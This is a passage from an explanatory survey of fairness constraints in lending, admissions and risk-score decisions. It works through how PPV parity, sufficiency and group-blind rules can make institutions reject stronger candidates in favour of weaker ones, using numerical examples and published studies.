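Under PPV parity, the bank refuses the best 32 applicants in the small group. Their average score is 0.88, and the bank would have expected to earn about 5.8 from each. In the same group, it lends to 17 people who score below 0.30. This means it refuses an applicant who scores 0.90 but lends to one who scores 0.10. The bank expects to lose about 0.8 on each of the 17 loans, and would have refused them without the requirement.

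Parity costs the bank 253, or 7 per cent of its profit. Most of that, 184, comes from refusing the 32 strong applicants. The bank also loses 13 on the weak borrowers in the small group and gives up 56 by turning away about 200 modestly profitable applicants in the large group.

The bank accepts these losses because its profit would be lower without upper-bound rules. It would then have to match a repayment rate of at least 0.60, which would raise the large group's threshold to 0.44 and exclude nearly 500 profitable applicants from that group. Profit would fall by 350, or 10 per cent. The upper-bound rule is therefore worth 96 to the bank, about 3 per cent of what it earns under parity.

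The disadvantaged group also gets more loans with the upper-bound rule than without it, 1,105 instead of 816, though it would get 1,303 if there were no requirement to equalise repayment rates. A bank that must equalise these rates can either hold the weaker group to a much higher standard, or turn away the stronger group's best applicants and raise the weaker group's standard by less.

Some common checks would not detect what the bank is doing. Repayment rates match exactly, and the true positive rates are close: of the people who would repay, 76 per cent in the large group and 77 per cent in the small group get loans. Without the requirement, these figures were 84 and 97 per cent, so the gap has almost closed because the bank now refuses more good applicants in both groups. Other rates show the problem. Among refused applicants, 22 per cent in the large group would have repaid, compared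 with 88 per cent in the small group. (Also requiring FOR parity would rule out this selection but introduce other distortions.) Of those who would default, 42 per cent in the large group get loans, compared with 95 per cent in the small group.

### Why group size decides it

Populations 2 and 3 differ only in the size of group 1, but one leads to ordinary thresholds and the other to an upper-bound rule. We can see why by supposing that the bank starts with a target of 0.60, with everyone in group 1 accepted, and then lowers the target to 0.59.

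In group 0, which has 2,000 members, the threshold falls from 0.44 to 0.42, and the newly accepted applicants earn the bank another 68. In group 1, the bank has to refuse everyone who scores above 0.93, nearly 3 per cent of the group. If group 1 has 200 members, these refusals cost the bank 36, which is less than the 68 it gains from group 0. If group 1 has 2,000 members, they cost 360, and the change leaves the bank worse off.

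The same calculation shows what happens at other sizes.

| Size of group 1 relative to group 0 | Best rule for group 1 |
|---|---|
| Less than about 20 per cent | Upper-bound rule |
| About 20 to 70 per cent | Lend to everyone |
| More than about 70 per cent | Ordinary threshold |

Below 20 per cent, the rule becomes harsher as the group shrinks. For a group so small that it hardly affects total profit, the bank sets the target at 0.51, the repayment rate that the large group has without any requirement. The bank therefore changes only its decisions about the small group. To lower that group's repayment rate to 0.51, it refuses every member who scores above 0.75, about 26 per cent of the group.

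### When ordinary thresholds are enough

Zeng and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion about PPV parity in the same year, by asking instead when an institution can be sure that ordinary group-specific thresholds are optimal. In their model, the institution gives each false positive a weight of c and each false negative a weight of 1 − c. Without a fairness requirement, the best rule is to select everyone who scores above c, so c is the break-even score, which is 0.3 in the running example.

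Their Condition 4.1 holds if, when the institution applies the threshold c to everyone, every group's PPV is at least as high as the highest base rate of any group. In that case, every optimal rule under PPV parity consists of ordinary thresholds.

The general proof is long, but the reason is fairly simple for two groups. Suppose the condition holds and the bank considers a target below the higher base rate. This target is also below the PPV that the group with the lower base rate has at the break-even threshold, so the bank must set that group's threshold below break-even and make some unprofitable loans. If the bank raises the target to the higher base rate, it drops some of these loans and accepts the strong applicants it was rejecting in the group with the higher base rate. Both changes increase its profit, so it never prefers the lower target.

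In population 1, the lowest PPV at a common threshold is 0.63 and the highest base rate is 0.60, so the condition holds. In population 3, the lowest PPV is 0.51 and the condition fails. It also fails in population 2, where the numbers are the same as in population 3 but ordinary thresholds are best. An upper-bound rule cannot arise if the condition holds, but may or may not arise if it fails, because the condition does not depend on group sizes.

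Theorem 4.3 covers part of the remaining ground. It concerns a majority whose PPV at the threshold c is lower than the minority's base rate. To match that base rate with ordinary thresholds, the institution would have to reject some majority candidates who score above c. Let δ₂ be the share of the majority whom it would reject although they score more than c + δ₁. The theorem states that no set of ordinary thresholds is optimal if the majority's share of the population exceeds

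2 / (2 + δ₁δ₂).

Zeng and colleagues prove it by constructing a better rule, which keeps the threshold c for the majority and selects the lowest scorers in the minority. Baumann and colleagues found the same kind of rule.

The theorem shows that upper-bound rules must arise when the minority is small enough, but it gives a poor estimate of how small that is. In population 3, about 12 per cent of the large group score between 0.37 and 0.44, so δ₁ = 0.07 and δ₂ = 0.12. These values are close to the best choice available. With them, the formula requires a majority of more than 99.6 per cent, but direct calculation shows that the upper-bound rule becomes optimal when the majority makes up about 83 per cent. Most of the difference arises because the proof uses a very crude limit on what the institution could lose in the minority.

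When the condition holds, a rule can achieve PPV parity with very little loss of accuracy. In one of Zeng and colleagues' simulations, 20 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other have the outcome, and the condition only just holds (0.613 against 0.60). Requiring exact PPV parity lowers the best possible accuracy from 78.1 to 77.8 per cent.

Little is known about how often the condition fails in practice. Zeng and colleagues checked it for 27 attributes in more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with men and women as the two groups, and it failed for one attribute, whether the person is young. Labelling photographs is very different from lending or hiring. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes ordinary thresholds as optimal in most cases and upper-bound rules as the exception. That seems plausible, since an upper-bound rule needs a large gap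 in base rates and usually also a fairly small group at the top, but neither team has surveyed real decisions to find out.

### Scarce places and generous lenders

Condition 4.1 always holds if no group's base rate exceeds the institution's break-even score c, because people who score above c succeed at a rate of at least c. An institution that knows its groups' base rates are all at or below c needs no further calculation to check the condition.

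For the bank, this means that an upper-bound rule can arise if it is a generous lender but not if it is a strict one. If a repaid loan earned 2 instead of 7 and a default still cost 3, the break-even score would be 0.6. Neither base rate in population 3 exceeds that, so an upper-bound rule could not arise. If a government guarantee instead covered all losses from defaults, a bank with no parity requirement would lend to everybody. With the requirement, it would still lend to nearly everyone in the large group, but in the small group it would refuse everyone with a score above about 0.57, which is 58 per cent of the group.

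Such a bank loses nothing by lending to weak borrowers, so it wants to lend to as many people in the large group as it can. Their repayment rate is then close to 0.40, and the bank has to bring the small group's rate down to that level. As it lends to more people in the large group, it rejects more good applicants from the small group.

Whether the shortcut applies depends on how high the break-even score is compared with the base rates. Zeng and colleagues name credit as an area where it is likely to apply, because a default usually costs a lender more than a repaid loan earns. But applicants for ordinary loans often repay at high rates. If a default costs nine times as much as a repaid loan earns, the break-even score is 0.9, and an upper-bound rule is still possible for a group in which 95 per cent of applicants would repay.

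They also treat hiring and school admissions, where applicants far outnumber places, as cases of low base rates. Scarcity does not by itself make base rates low, since most applicants to a selective university might well be able to graduate. Their conclusion is still right, but for a different reason. With a fixed number of places, Lemma 2 implies that the institution should choose the highest target at which it can still fill them all. That target will not fall below the better group's base rate as long as the institution can fill the places with members of the better group and the strongest members of the other.

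In population 3, the limit is 1,016 loans, made up of all 200 members of the small group and the best 816 of the large one. If the bank has money for only 500 loans, its thresholds are about 0.60 for the large group and 0.50 for the small one, and 71 per cent of borrowers repay. The disadvantaged group faces the higher threshold, but the bank still accepts the best applicants in both groups. If it has to make 1,400 loans, it must refuse everyone in the small group who scores above about 0.77.

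An upper-bound rule is therefore unlikely at a university that admits one applicant in twenty. It is more likely where an institution accepts most applicants, as some lenders do, or must fill a large quota.

### What the result depends on

Baumann and colleagues assume very large groups with applicants at every score from 0 to 1. Benger and Ligett call such assumptions strong, since many real systems use a limited number of score values. With few values, the bank usually cannot meet the target by setting a cutoff between two scores, so it needs a lottery to choose among applicants who share a score.

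For example, suppose 10 per cent of a group score 0.2, 50 per cent score 0.5 and 40 per cent score 0.8, which gives a base rate of 0.59. If the target is 0.55, refusing everyone who scores 0.8 would lower the repayment rate too far, to 0.45. The bank instead refuses two in five of them at random and lends to everyone else, so every applicant it refuses has the highest score.

Gaps in the range of scores can also make parity impossible. If everyone in one group scores above 0.7 and everyone in the other below 0.6, no selection that includes people from both groups has equal repayment rates. Small groups cause a milder version of the problem, because a bank with a few dozen applicants can rarely match two averages exactly. Baumann and colleagues therefore accept approximate equality, and their proofs still hold.

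Deliberately allowing a gap, instead of requiring exact parity, has a much larger effect. If the two repayment rates in population 3 could differ by 5 percentage points, the bank would lend to everyone in the small group, of whom 60 per cent repay, and keep the large group's threshold at 0.36, where 55 per cent of borrowers repay. The bank would no longer need the upper-bound rule, the large group would get almost as many loans as under exact parity, and profit would rise from 3,145 to about 3,320. Five points is only just enough for this, and with a smaller allowance the bank would still refuse some of the small group's top scorers, though fewer than under exact parity.

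**An institution that cares only about its payoff.** Baumann, Hannák and Heitz write in *Fair Machine Learning Through Post-processing*, a later summary of their work, that any rational decision maker would be willing to leave out the most promising people in such a case. This is true only if the decision maker has no goal beyond the payoffs in the formula. A bank that would give up 3 per cent of its profit to avoid turning away its best applicants would lend to everyone in the small group instead. Many banks probably would, if only because it is hard to explain to people that they were refused for being too creditworthy. The risk of rejecting the best applicants is greater when software searches for the most profitable compliant rule and nobody checks whom it rejects.

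The model assumes that applicants do not react to the rule, but an upper bound gives strong applicants in the small group a reason to look worse. Someone with a score of 0.9 could get a loan by missing a few payments elsewhere or by leaving good records out of the application. If many people did this, scores would no longer match the repayment rates the bank relies on. The bank could hardly keep the rule secret for long in a small community.

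**Correct scores and known groups.** The bank must know each applicant's group, which Baumann's dissertation lists as a practical limitation of this kind of method. It also needs sound data on outcomes. According to the 2023 summary, adjusting decision rules after training can cope with several kinds of bias in the data, but works less well when the recorded outcome is wrong. If the bank's records miss many of the small group's repayments, the bank equalises recorded rates rather than real ones. It may then mistake the group for a weak one and raise the threshold for people who in fact repay more often than anyone else.

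## When success rates must match among both selected and rejected

Under PPV parity in population 3, refused applicants in the small group were far more likely to repay than those in the large one. Sufficiency prohibits this gap by also requiring FOR parity. That excludes the upper-bound rule, but the bank then usually has to use a lottery in one of the groups, so strong applicants can be refused by chance.

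### What the base rate determines

Let b be a group's base rate, s the share of the group that gets loans, v its PPV and w its FOR. Because the base rate is a weighted average of the PPV and the FOR,

b = sv + (1 − s)w, and so s = (b − w)/(v − w).

Under sufficiency, v and w are the same in both groups, so each group's base rate determines its selection rate.

Requiring both the PPV and the FOR to match across groups rules out the upper bound in population 3. There the common PPV lay between the two base rates, so the FOR was below both base rates in the large group and above both in the small one. To match both the PPV and the FOR, the bank needs a PPV that is either above both base rates or below both, and a PPV below both is never its best choice.

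The formula also implies that the two selection rates differ by (b₁ − b₀)/(v − w). Since v − w is less than 1 unless predictions are perfect, sufficiency makes the gap in selection rates larger than the gap in base rates.

Ordinary thresholds usually can't satisfy both requirements. With one threshold per group, the bank has two numbers to adjust and two equations to satisfy, so it has at best a few isolated solutions. Sometimes there are none. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two groups whose scores run from 0.1 to 0.9. One group's scores are spread evenly, the other's bunch around 0.5, and both base rates are 0.5. Because the base rates are equal, sufficiency requires equal selection rates. But if the bank accepts the same top share of each group, the evenly spread group always has the higher PPV.

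### The attainable pairs of PPV and FOR

Suppose we plot a group's PPV on the horizontal axis and its FOR on the vertical axis. A bank that approves people at random gets the point (b, b), because approved and refused applicants would both repay at the base rate b. For a fixed selection rate, all attainable pairs lie on a straight line that runs down and to the right from that point. The far end of the line is the pair produced by the ordinary threshold, which separates good risks from bad ones as well as the scores allow.

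Benger and Ligett show how to reach every point in between. The bank follows the threshold with probability η, and otherwise ignores the score and approves the applicant with probability s. The selection rate stays at s, the PPV becomes ηv + (1 − η)b and the FOR becomes ηw + (1 − η)b. The attainable region therefore consists of all the line segments from (b, b) to the threshold curve. That curve slopes upwards because a stricter bank has better borrowers but also refuses better applicants.

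In group 0 of population 2, a threshold of 0.44 gives a PPV of 0.60 and a FOR of 0.26. If the bank keeps the PPV at 0.60, it can raise the FOR to any value below the base rate of 0.40 by making fewer loans, but it cannot lower the FOR below 0.26.

A rule satisfies sufficiency if its pair of success rates lies in both groups' regions. The overlap shrinks as the number of groups grows, and it can be empty. When it is empty, only degenerate rules remain, such as lending to everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Benger and Ligett point out that this technically satisfies sufficiency, because the two groups never receive the same decision and so there are no outcomes to compare.

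### Unfairness in all but one group

Theorem 4 of Baumann and colleagues states that if sufficiency is possible, the best rule violates within-group fairness in every group except one.

At any given PPV, each group has a lowest attainable FOR, which it reaches with its ordinary threshold. The common FOR cannot be below the highest of these minimums. The group with the highest minimum keeps its threshold. For every other group, the bank has to raise the FOR without changing the PPV, so it must make fewer loans while keeping the borrowers' average score the same. No other threshold has that PPV, so the bank must refuse someone who scores higher than one of its borrowers. One way, which Baumann and colleagues suggest, is to keep the threshold and approve everyone above it with the same probability, so that the best applicant has no better chance than one who barely qualifies.

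The paper mentions an exception to the theorem. Both groups can use ordinary thresholds where the two threshold curves cross. In population 2 they cross at thresholds of 0.56 for group 0 and 0.44 for group 1, with a PPV of 0.68 and a FOR of 0.32. The paper treats this as chance, but the bank may have a reason to choose the crossing. If a default cost as much as a repaid loan earned, the break-even score would be 0.5, and these thresholds would be the most profitable way to satisfy sufficiency in population 2. No applicant would then be rejected while a lower-scoring member of the same group got a loan.

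With the running example's break-even score of 0.3, the two thresholds would cost the bank 14 per cent of its expected profit and give loans to 23 per cent of group 0 and 77 per cent of group 1. The bank would lose only about 5 per cent, roughly the cost of PPV parity alone, if it set group 0's threshold at 0.44 and lent to everyone in group 1 except one or two people with scores near 0.26. It has to refuse somebody in group 1, or the group's FOR would be undefined. This rule violates within-group fairness, since people with scores of 0.05 get loans while those one or two people don't, but the violation harms hardly anyone.

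The same approach is best in population 3, where it produces almost the same outcome as PPV parity with upper-bound rules prohibited. The small group's strongest applicants regain access to loans, but the disadvantaged group gets nearly 300 fewer loans than under PPV parity alone.

### A lottery with three scores

The lottery can do more harm when the bank predicts repayment better for one group than for the other. Suppose each group has 100 applicants.

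| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 with a score of 0.2 | 40 with a score of 0.1 |
| Middling | 20 with a score of 0.5 | 20 with a score of 0.5 |
| Strong | 40 with a score of 0.8 | 40 with a score of 0.9 |

Both base rates are 0.5. Without a fairness requirement, the bank lends to the middling and strong applicants, 60 in each group. In group A, 42 of them repay, so the PPV is 0.70 and the FOR is 0.20. In group B, 46 repay, so the PPV is 0.77 and the FOR is 0.10.

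Because the base rates are equal, sufficiency requires the bank to make the same number of loans in each group. At any number of loans, the best borrowers in A repay less often than the best in B. The bank cannot improve its predictions for A, so it has to choose worse borrowers in B. Its best option is to keep its rule for A and make 60 loans in B that bring 42 repayments instead of 46.

Benger and Ligett's mixture does this with η = 0.75. For three quarters of B's applicants, chosen at random, the bank follows the threshold. It approves the rest with probability 0.6, whatever their score. A strong or middling applicant has a 90 per cent chance of a loan (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6), and a weak one 15 per cent. The first two rows below show the resulting loans, and the other two show alternatives that also satisfy sufficiency.

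| Loans in group B | Strong (of 40) | Middling (of 20) | Weak (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Mixture with a coin flip | 36 | 18 | 6 |
| Refuse only strong applicants | 35 | 20 | 5 |
| Refuse only middling applicants | 40 | 10 | 10 |

On average, four strong and two middling applicants lose their loans under the mixture. Six weak applicants get loans instead, and about five of them will default, which may damage their credit. The bank's expected profit falls from 520 to 480. Nobody in group A gains, because A's applicants get the same loans either way.

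The last three rows all have a PPV of 0.70, a FOR of 0.20 and a profit of 480, so the bank can't choose between them on profit or on the fairness requirement. It can protect its strongest applicants, but only by turning away half of the middling ones and making more loans that will probably end in default.

### Finding the best rule for real scores

Benger and Ligett give an algorithm that solves the problem exactly for scores with a limited number of values, such as COMPAS, which rates defendants from 1 to 10. They use a soft threshold, which draws lots among the people who score exactly at the threshold, and prove that it gives the highest PPV and the lowest FOR at any given selection rate.

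1. For each group, compute the PPV and FOR of every threshold. Soft thresholds join these points into a curve.
2. At each PPV, take the higher of the two groups' minimum FORs. This traces the lower edge of the overlap. The two curves can cross at most twice between neighbouring thresholds, and solving a quadratic equation finds the crossings.
3. Find the point on the edge with the lowest expected loss. The best rule always lies on the edge because, for any overall selection rate, a higher PPV means a lower loss. This again takes only quadratic equations.
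4. Compute each group's selection rate from the chosen PPV and FOR. Give each group the soft threshold with that selection rate, and mix in a coin flip for any group whose curve lies below the chosen point.

The algorithm needs only calibrated scores, their distribution in each group and each person's group membership. If the scores are wrong by at most ε, the groups' PPVs differ by at most 2ε, and so do their FORs.

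Benger and Ligett tested it on three datasets, looking for the most accurate rule. The first contains US credit scores, and the task is to predict which borrowers will not default. In the second, from COMPAS, the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years, so being selected means being classed as a future reoffender. The third is California census data, and the task is to predict whose income exceeds $50,000. The table lists white people or men first, then Black people or women.

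| | Credit | COMPAS | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the requirement | 88.2% | 66.3% | 81.9% |
| Accuracy under sufficiency | 86.8% | 65.6% | 81.7% |
| PPV without it | 0.91 and 0.79 | 0.66 and 0.68 | 0.80 and 0.76 |
| PPV under sufficiency | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| FOR without it | 0.20 and 0.13 | 0.33 and 0.36 | 0.17 and 0.14 |
| FOR under sufficiency | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

Accuracy falls by at most 1.4 percentage points. The income figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data. Gaps of about half a percentage point remained in those figures because the income scores were only roughly calibrated.

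The base-rate identity shows who gains and who loses, which the accuracy figures do not. If a group's PPV and FOR both rise while its base rate stays the same, its selection rate must have fallen. In the credit data, both rates rise for Black applicants and slightly for white applicants, so sufficiency reduces lending to both groups. In the income data, the rule classifies fewer women and more men as high earners. In the COMPAS data, both rates fall for Black defendants, so the rule classifies more of them as future reoffenders. It selects every Black defendant with a score of 5 or more and uses a lottery for white defendants, for whom the nearest ordinary threshold is 6.

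Besides the most accurate rule that satisfies sufficiency, Benger and Ligett look for the one that comes closest to equalised odds, meaning equal true positive and false positive rates across groups. For COMPAS, that rule has a PPV of 0.68 and a FOR of 0.36, the same values that Black defendants have when no fairness requirement applies. It therefore changes only how white defendants are treated. Its accuracy is 65.3 per cent, 0.4 points below that of the most accurate rule under sufficiency.

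### Lotteries at the threshold and lotteries among the strong

The soft threshold and the coin flip are both lotteries. A soft threshold draws lots only among people with the same score, so nobody loses a place to someone with a lower score. The coin flip can reject the best candidate in a group and accept a much weaker one. A soft threshold is needed only because scores are coarse, so it affects fewer people as scores get finer, but finer scores do not remove the need for the coin flip. The credit data have about 200 score values, enough to make the threshold curves look almost smooth, yet the best rule for white applicants still cannot be a threshold.

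Equalised odds can also require a lottery among strong candidates, as the example with three scores shows. The mixture there gives both groups a true positive rate of 42/50 = 0.84 and a false positive rate of 18/50 = 0.36. Short of accepting or refusing everyone, no pair of thresholds, hard or soft, could equalise both rates, because at any common selection rate group B's threshold catches more of those who would repay. The bank again has two equations to satisfy, so it has to randomise some decisions in the group it predicts better. Equal opportunity alone avoids this problem because it equalises only the true positive rate.

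### Letting the system abstain

Canetti and colleagues avoid the lottery differently, by letting the system leave some cases undecided and pass them on, for instance to a human expert. Each group gets two thresholds. The system accepts people above the upper one, refuses those below the lower one and abstains in between. Raising the upper threshold raises the PPV and lowering the lower threshold reduces the FOR, so the institution can adjust the two rates separately. The identity no longer links the rates, because undecided cases count towards neither. Canetti and colleagues prove that two thresholds per group are enough to equalise both rates if the same score values occur in every group.

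In a smooth version of their earlier example, one group's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the other's follow the density 6p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.5. The system decides every case in the first group with a threshold of 0.5, but in the second it abstains when the score is between 0.39 and 0.61. Both groups then have a PPV of 0.75 and a FOR of 0.25. Strong candidates no longer lose to weaker ones, but about 32 per cent of the second group, whose outcomes are harder to predict, have to wait for another decision, while nobody in the first group does.

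A rule that leaves some cases undecided can still hold the disadvantaged group to a higher standard. Canetti and colleagues applied two thresholds to the COMPAS scores of 5,278 Black and white defendants and approximately equalised both success rates while leaving fewer than 20 per cent of cases undecided. The resulting rule was much stricter for Black defendants than for white ones.

They also tried a more ambitious method that abstains at random, at rates set by score and group, so that the remaining cases have the same score distribution in both groups. Any single threshold then equalises the PPV, the FOR and both error rates among the decided cases. Abstaining only on white defendants left about a quarter of all cases undecided, including two thirds of the white defendants, while abstaining only on Black defendants left 36 per cent undecided. This method reintroduces a lottery, since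 it can abstain on people whose scores are clear while deciding others with the same score.

Someone still has to decide the cases that the system hands over. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that equal rates among the cases the system decides guarantee nothing about the whole process. When base rates differ, the whole process cannot equalise all four rates unless its decisions are perfect. They suggest that the process might still count as procedurally fair if the second decision maker never made a mistake, a condition that few courts or lenders could meet.

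## When the rule may not use group membership

All the rules so far require the institution to know each person's group. A bank may lack this information, or the law may forbid the bank to use it. If the bank still has to meet a parity target, it needs a group-blind rule, which gives the same decision to everyone with the same features. Features are the facts the bank records about an applicant, such as income or length of credit history.

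Under statistical parity and equal opportunity, the best group-blind rule usually favours some weaker candidates over stronger ones from the same group, which the best group-aware rule never does. The group-blind rule can also reduce the selection rate of the group that the fairness requirement was supposed to help.

### A threshold that depends on a person's features

Yang and colleagues, who proved that group-aware rules under these measures never harm the group that is behind, found no such guarantee for group-blind rules. They again call a group disadvantaged if it has the lower value of the rate that the institution must equalise. Let p(x) be the share of applicants with features x who would repay, and let A = 1 stand for the advantaged group and A = 0 for the disadvantaged one. Under statistical parity, the best group-blind rule is to lend if

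p(x) > c + λν(x), where ν(x) = P(A=1 ∣ x)/P(A=1) − P(A=0 ∣ x)/P(A=0).

Here c is the break-even score, 0.3 in the running example. The term ν(x) is positive if the features are more common in the advantaged group, negative if they are more common in the disadvantaged group, and zero if they are equally common in both. The bank sets λ just high enough to meet the requirement and uses the same value for every applicant.

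A loan to someone with features x changes the gap in selection rates in proportion to ν(x). Under the formula, the bank therefore acts as if it paid a charge on loans that widen the gap and received a subsidy on loans that narrow it. For equal opportunity, ν(x) compares how common the features are among the people in each group who would repay. For false positive rate parity, it compares how common they are among those who would default.

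If the features revealed everyone's group, the formula would give the same thresholds as a group-aware rule, but features usually give only partial information about group membership. Yang and colleagues call features advantaged-like if they raise the threshold and disadvantaged-like if they lower it. A masked candidate belongs to one group but has features typical of the other. Masked members of the disadvantaged group face a higher threshold than they would without a fairness requirement, because the bank cannot tell them apart from advantaged applicants with the same features, while masked members of the advantaged group face a lower one.

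### An example in which both groups lose

Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a loan, and the bank knows only whether each applicant has a long or short credit record. People with the same record repay equally often in both groups. A repaid loan earns 7 and a default costs 3, as before.

| | Long record | Short record |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 80 | 20 |
| Disadvantaged group | 40 | 60 |
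| Share who would repay | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Expected gain per loan | 1 | −2 |

Without a requirement, the bank lends to everyone with a long record, which is 80 per cent of the advantaged group and 40 per cent of the disadvantaged group. Suppose the gap between these two rates may be at most 20 percentage points. Refusing everyone with a long record would close the gap completely at a cost of 120, while also lending to everyone with a short record would close it at a cost of 160. The bank therefore halves the gap in the cheaper way, by refusing a random half of the applicants with long records.

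| | No requirement | Group-blind rule | Group-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to the advantaged group | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Loans to the disadvantaged group | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Expected profit | 120 | 60 | 100 |

Twenty masked members of the disadvantaged group lose their loans, and nobody gains one. In the formula, λ is 0.15. The threshold for a long record rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Applicants with long records score exactly 0.4, so the bank has to draw lots among them. The threshold for a short record falls to 0.15, but applicants with short records, who make up most of the disadvantaged group, score only 0.1 and still don't qualify.

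Exact parity would be worse. With only two kinds of record, the groups' selection rates match only if the bank lends to the same share of people with each kind of record. Lending to everyone would lose 40, so the bank would lend to nobody. A bank that could use group membership could make 40 loans in each group and earn 80.

A small change in the numbers reverses the result. If 20 per cent of the people with short records would repay, the bank would lose only 1 on each loan to them, so it would prefer to close the gap by making more loans. With the same allowed gap of 20 points, it would lend to half of them, and the groups would get 90 and 70 loans. Under exact parity, everyone would get a loan.

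### When both rates fall or both rise

Yang and colleagues' general conditions compare the cost of closing the gap in these two ways. For each set of features, they calculate

ζ(x) = (p(x) − c)/ν(x),

which is the distance from the break-even score divided by the effect on the gap. Both groups' rates fall, or at least do not rise, if the highest ζ among advantaged-like features is no higher than the lowest ζ among disadvantaged-like features. Every refusal that would narrow the gap is then at least as cheap as any new loan that would do so. Both rates rise or stay the same if the highest ζ among disadvantaged-like features is below the lowest among advantaged-like features. In the example, ζ is 0.15 for a long record and 0.2 for a short one, so both rates fall. In the version with better repayment, the value for a short record drops to 0.1, and both rise.

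These conditions are sufficient but very demanding. A real bank will usually have applicants of both kinds near the break-even score, so it will make some new loans and some new refusals, and neither condition will hold. Both groups can still lose, depending on how many members of each group are among the applicants whose outcomes change. The effect can also reverse as the requirement gets stricter. A group's rate may fall below its original level when the law allows a moderate gap, but rise above it when the law allows only a small one. These results are theoretical, so they do not show how often both groups lose in practice.

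### Why stronger candidates lose to weaker ones

Suppose a group-blind rule accepts people with one set of features and rejects people with another set who are more likely to repay. If both groups have members with each set, the rule rejects better candidates in both groups. A group-blind rule can therefore respect the order within groups only if it applies one threshold to everyone, and a single threshold usually leaves selection rates unequal. Divol and Gaucher (2024) prove a similar result for numerical predictions, such as salaries, in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*. If the features never fully reveal a person's group and the unconstrained predictions violate parity, every group-blind prediction that achieves parity must change the order within groups.

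Economists had already studied this problem in college admissions. Chan and Eyster (2000), in *Does Banning Affirmative Action Harm College Student Quality?*, found that an admissions office barred from considering group membership will generally not choose the best candidates from either group, and will admit some students by lottery to achieve diversity. They considered only rules under which a higher test score never reduces an applicant's chances. Ray and Sethi (2009), in *A Remark on Color-Blind Affirmative Action*, dropped this restriction and proved that, under very mild conditions, the best group-blind rule admits some students while rejecting higher-scoring students from the same group.

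In their numerical example, a college has places for a quarter of its applicants. Black students make up 40 per cent of applicants, and the college wants them to have 20 per cent of the places. The average test score is 0 for Black applicants and 1.6 for white applicants, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 in each group.

| Rule | Who gets in | Average score of those admitted (Black, white) |
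|---|---|---|
| No diversity target | Above 1.76 | 1.99, 2.27 |
| Group-aware | Above 0.81 if Black, above 1.90 if white | 1.16, 2.37 |
| Best group-blind | Between 0.07 and 0.30, or above 1.94 | 0.23, 2.28 |
| Best group-blind if a higher score may not hurt | Above 2.13, and 14% of those between −0.92 and 2.13 | 0.15, 2.15 |

The best group-blind rule admits applicants who score from 0.07 to 0.30 because about 82 per cent of them are Black. A third of all Black applicants score between 0.30 and 1.94, and the college rejects them even though it admits applicants with lower scores. This resembles an upper-bound rule, except that the college also admits the top applicants, who score above 1.94. Ray and Sethi point out that the gap between Black and white students' average scores is much larger under either group-blind rule than under the group-aware one, which could reinforce the stereotypes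 that diversity is supposed to break down.

A college could hardly announce such a rule, but it could get a similar result by recruiting from elite schools and from largely segregated schools with low test scores. Chicago's selective public high schools have used a plan roughly like this since 2010, when it replaced racial quotas. The city divides neighbourhoods into four tiers by income, education and similar measures. It awards 30 per cent of places by score alone and reserves 17.5 per cent for each tier. A high-scoring Black student from a wealthy neighbourhood is a masked candidate.

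In *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action*, Ellison and Pathak (2021) compared the race-neutral plan with race-based alternatives at the two most selective schools. Under the race-neutral plan, the schools rejected many high-achieving minority and low-income students and admitted others with much lower scores than anyone a race-based plan would have admitted. A race-based plan could have achieved the same racial diversity with only about a quarter of the drop in average entrance scores. Measuring neighbourhoods better could improve the race-neutral plan, but even complex plans built with machine learning were far less efficient than race-based ones.

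### The hair-length experiment

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) gave the best-known warning in computer science. It examined methods that use group membership to train a model but not to make decisions with it. Supporters hoped these methods could equalise selection rates without treating anyone differently because of their group.

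The first experiment used 2,000 invented job applicants. Past employers had hired on work experience alone, and men had 11 years on average while women had 5. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. (This follows the paper's text, but its printed formulas give the longer hair to the more experienced group.) Lipton and colleagues then trained a group-blind model to equalise hiring rates, and it came close by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old rule would have hired, and accepted several long-haired men whom the old rule would have rejected.

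The second experiment used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so Lipton and colleagues created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features were weak predictors of gender. Given a random man and a random woman, a model could tell which was the woman 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. In the half of the data they kept for testing, the group-blind method changed 43 applicants from admitted to rejected. Five of them were women, all with features more typical of men.

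This direct harm is modest, but the method also achieved little. It raised women's admission rate from 71.4 to 77.6 per cent of men's, and could not raise it further. Separate thresholds for men and women raised it to 78.3 per cent with the same accuracy, and to almost 100 per cent with a loss of less than one percentage point in accuracy.

Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The table gives the protected group's selection rate as a percentage of the other group's. The last column gives this percentage for thresholds that are as accurate as the group-blind method.

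| Predicted outcome | No requirement | Group-blind method | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 31 | 29 | 53 |
| Customer subscribes | 82 | 102 | 100 |
| Credit card default | 88 | 85 | 100 |
| Employee leaves | 65 | 69 | 100 |
| Customer leaves | 49 | 84 | 100 |

Separate thresholds did clearly better in four of the five. But the group-blind method was only an approximation, and in the credit data it reduced accuracy from 82 to 74 per cent while making the rates slightly less equal. Some of its poor results may therefore come from the software rather than from ignoring group membership. Lipton and colleagues also proved that, at the same selection rates, no group-blind rule can be more accurate than the best separate thresholds.

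They concluded that an institution that equalises selection rates should do so openly, with group-specific thresholds. These thresholds keep the ranking of candidates within each group, and the institution can set them so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place. Policymakers can also see and debate a threshold more easily than a setting inside a training method. A group-blind method gives institutions a reason to collect features that predict group membership, even features unrelated to the outcome.

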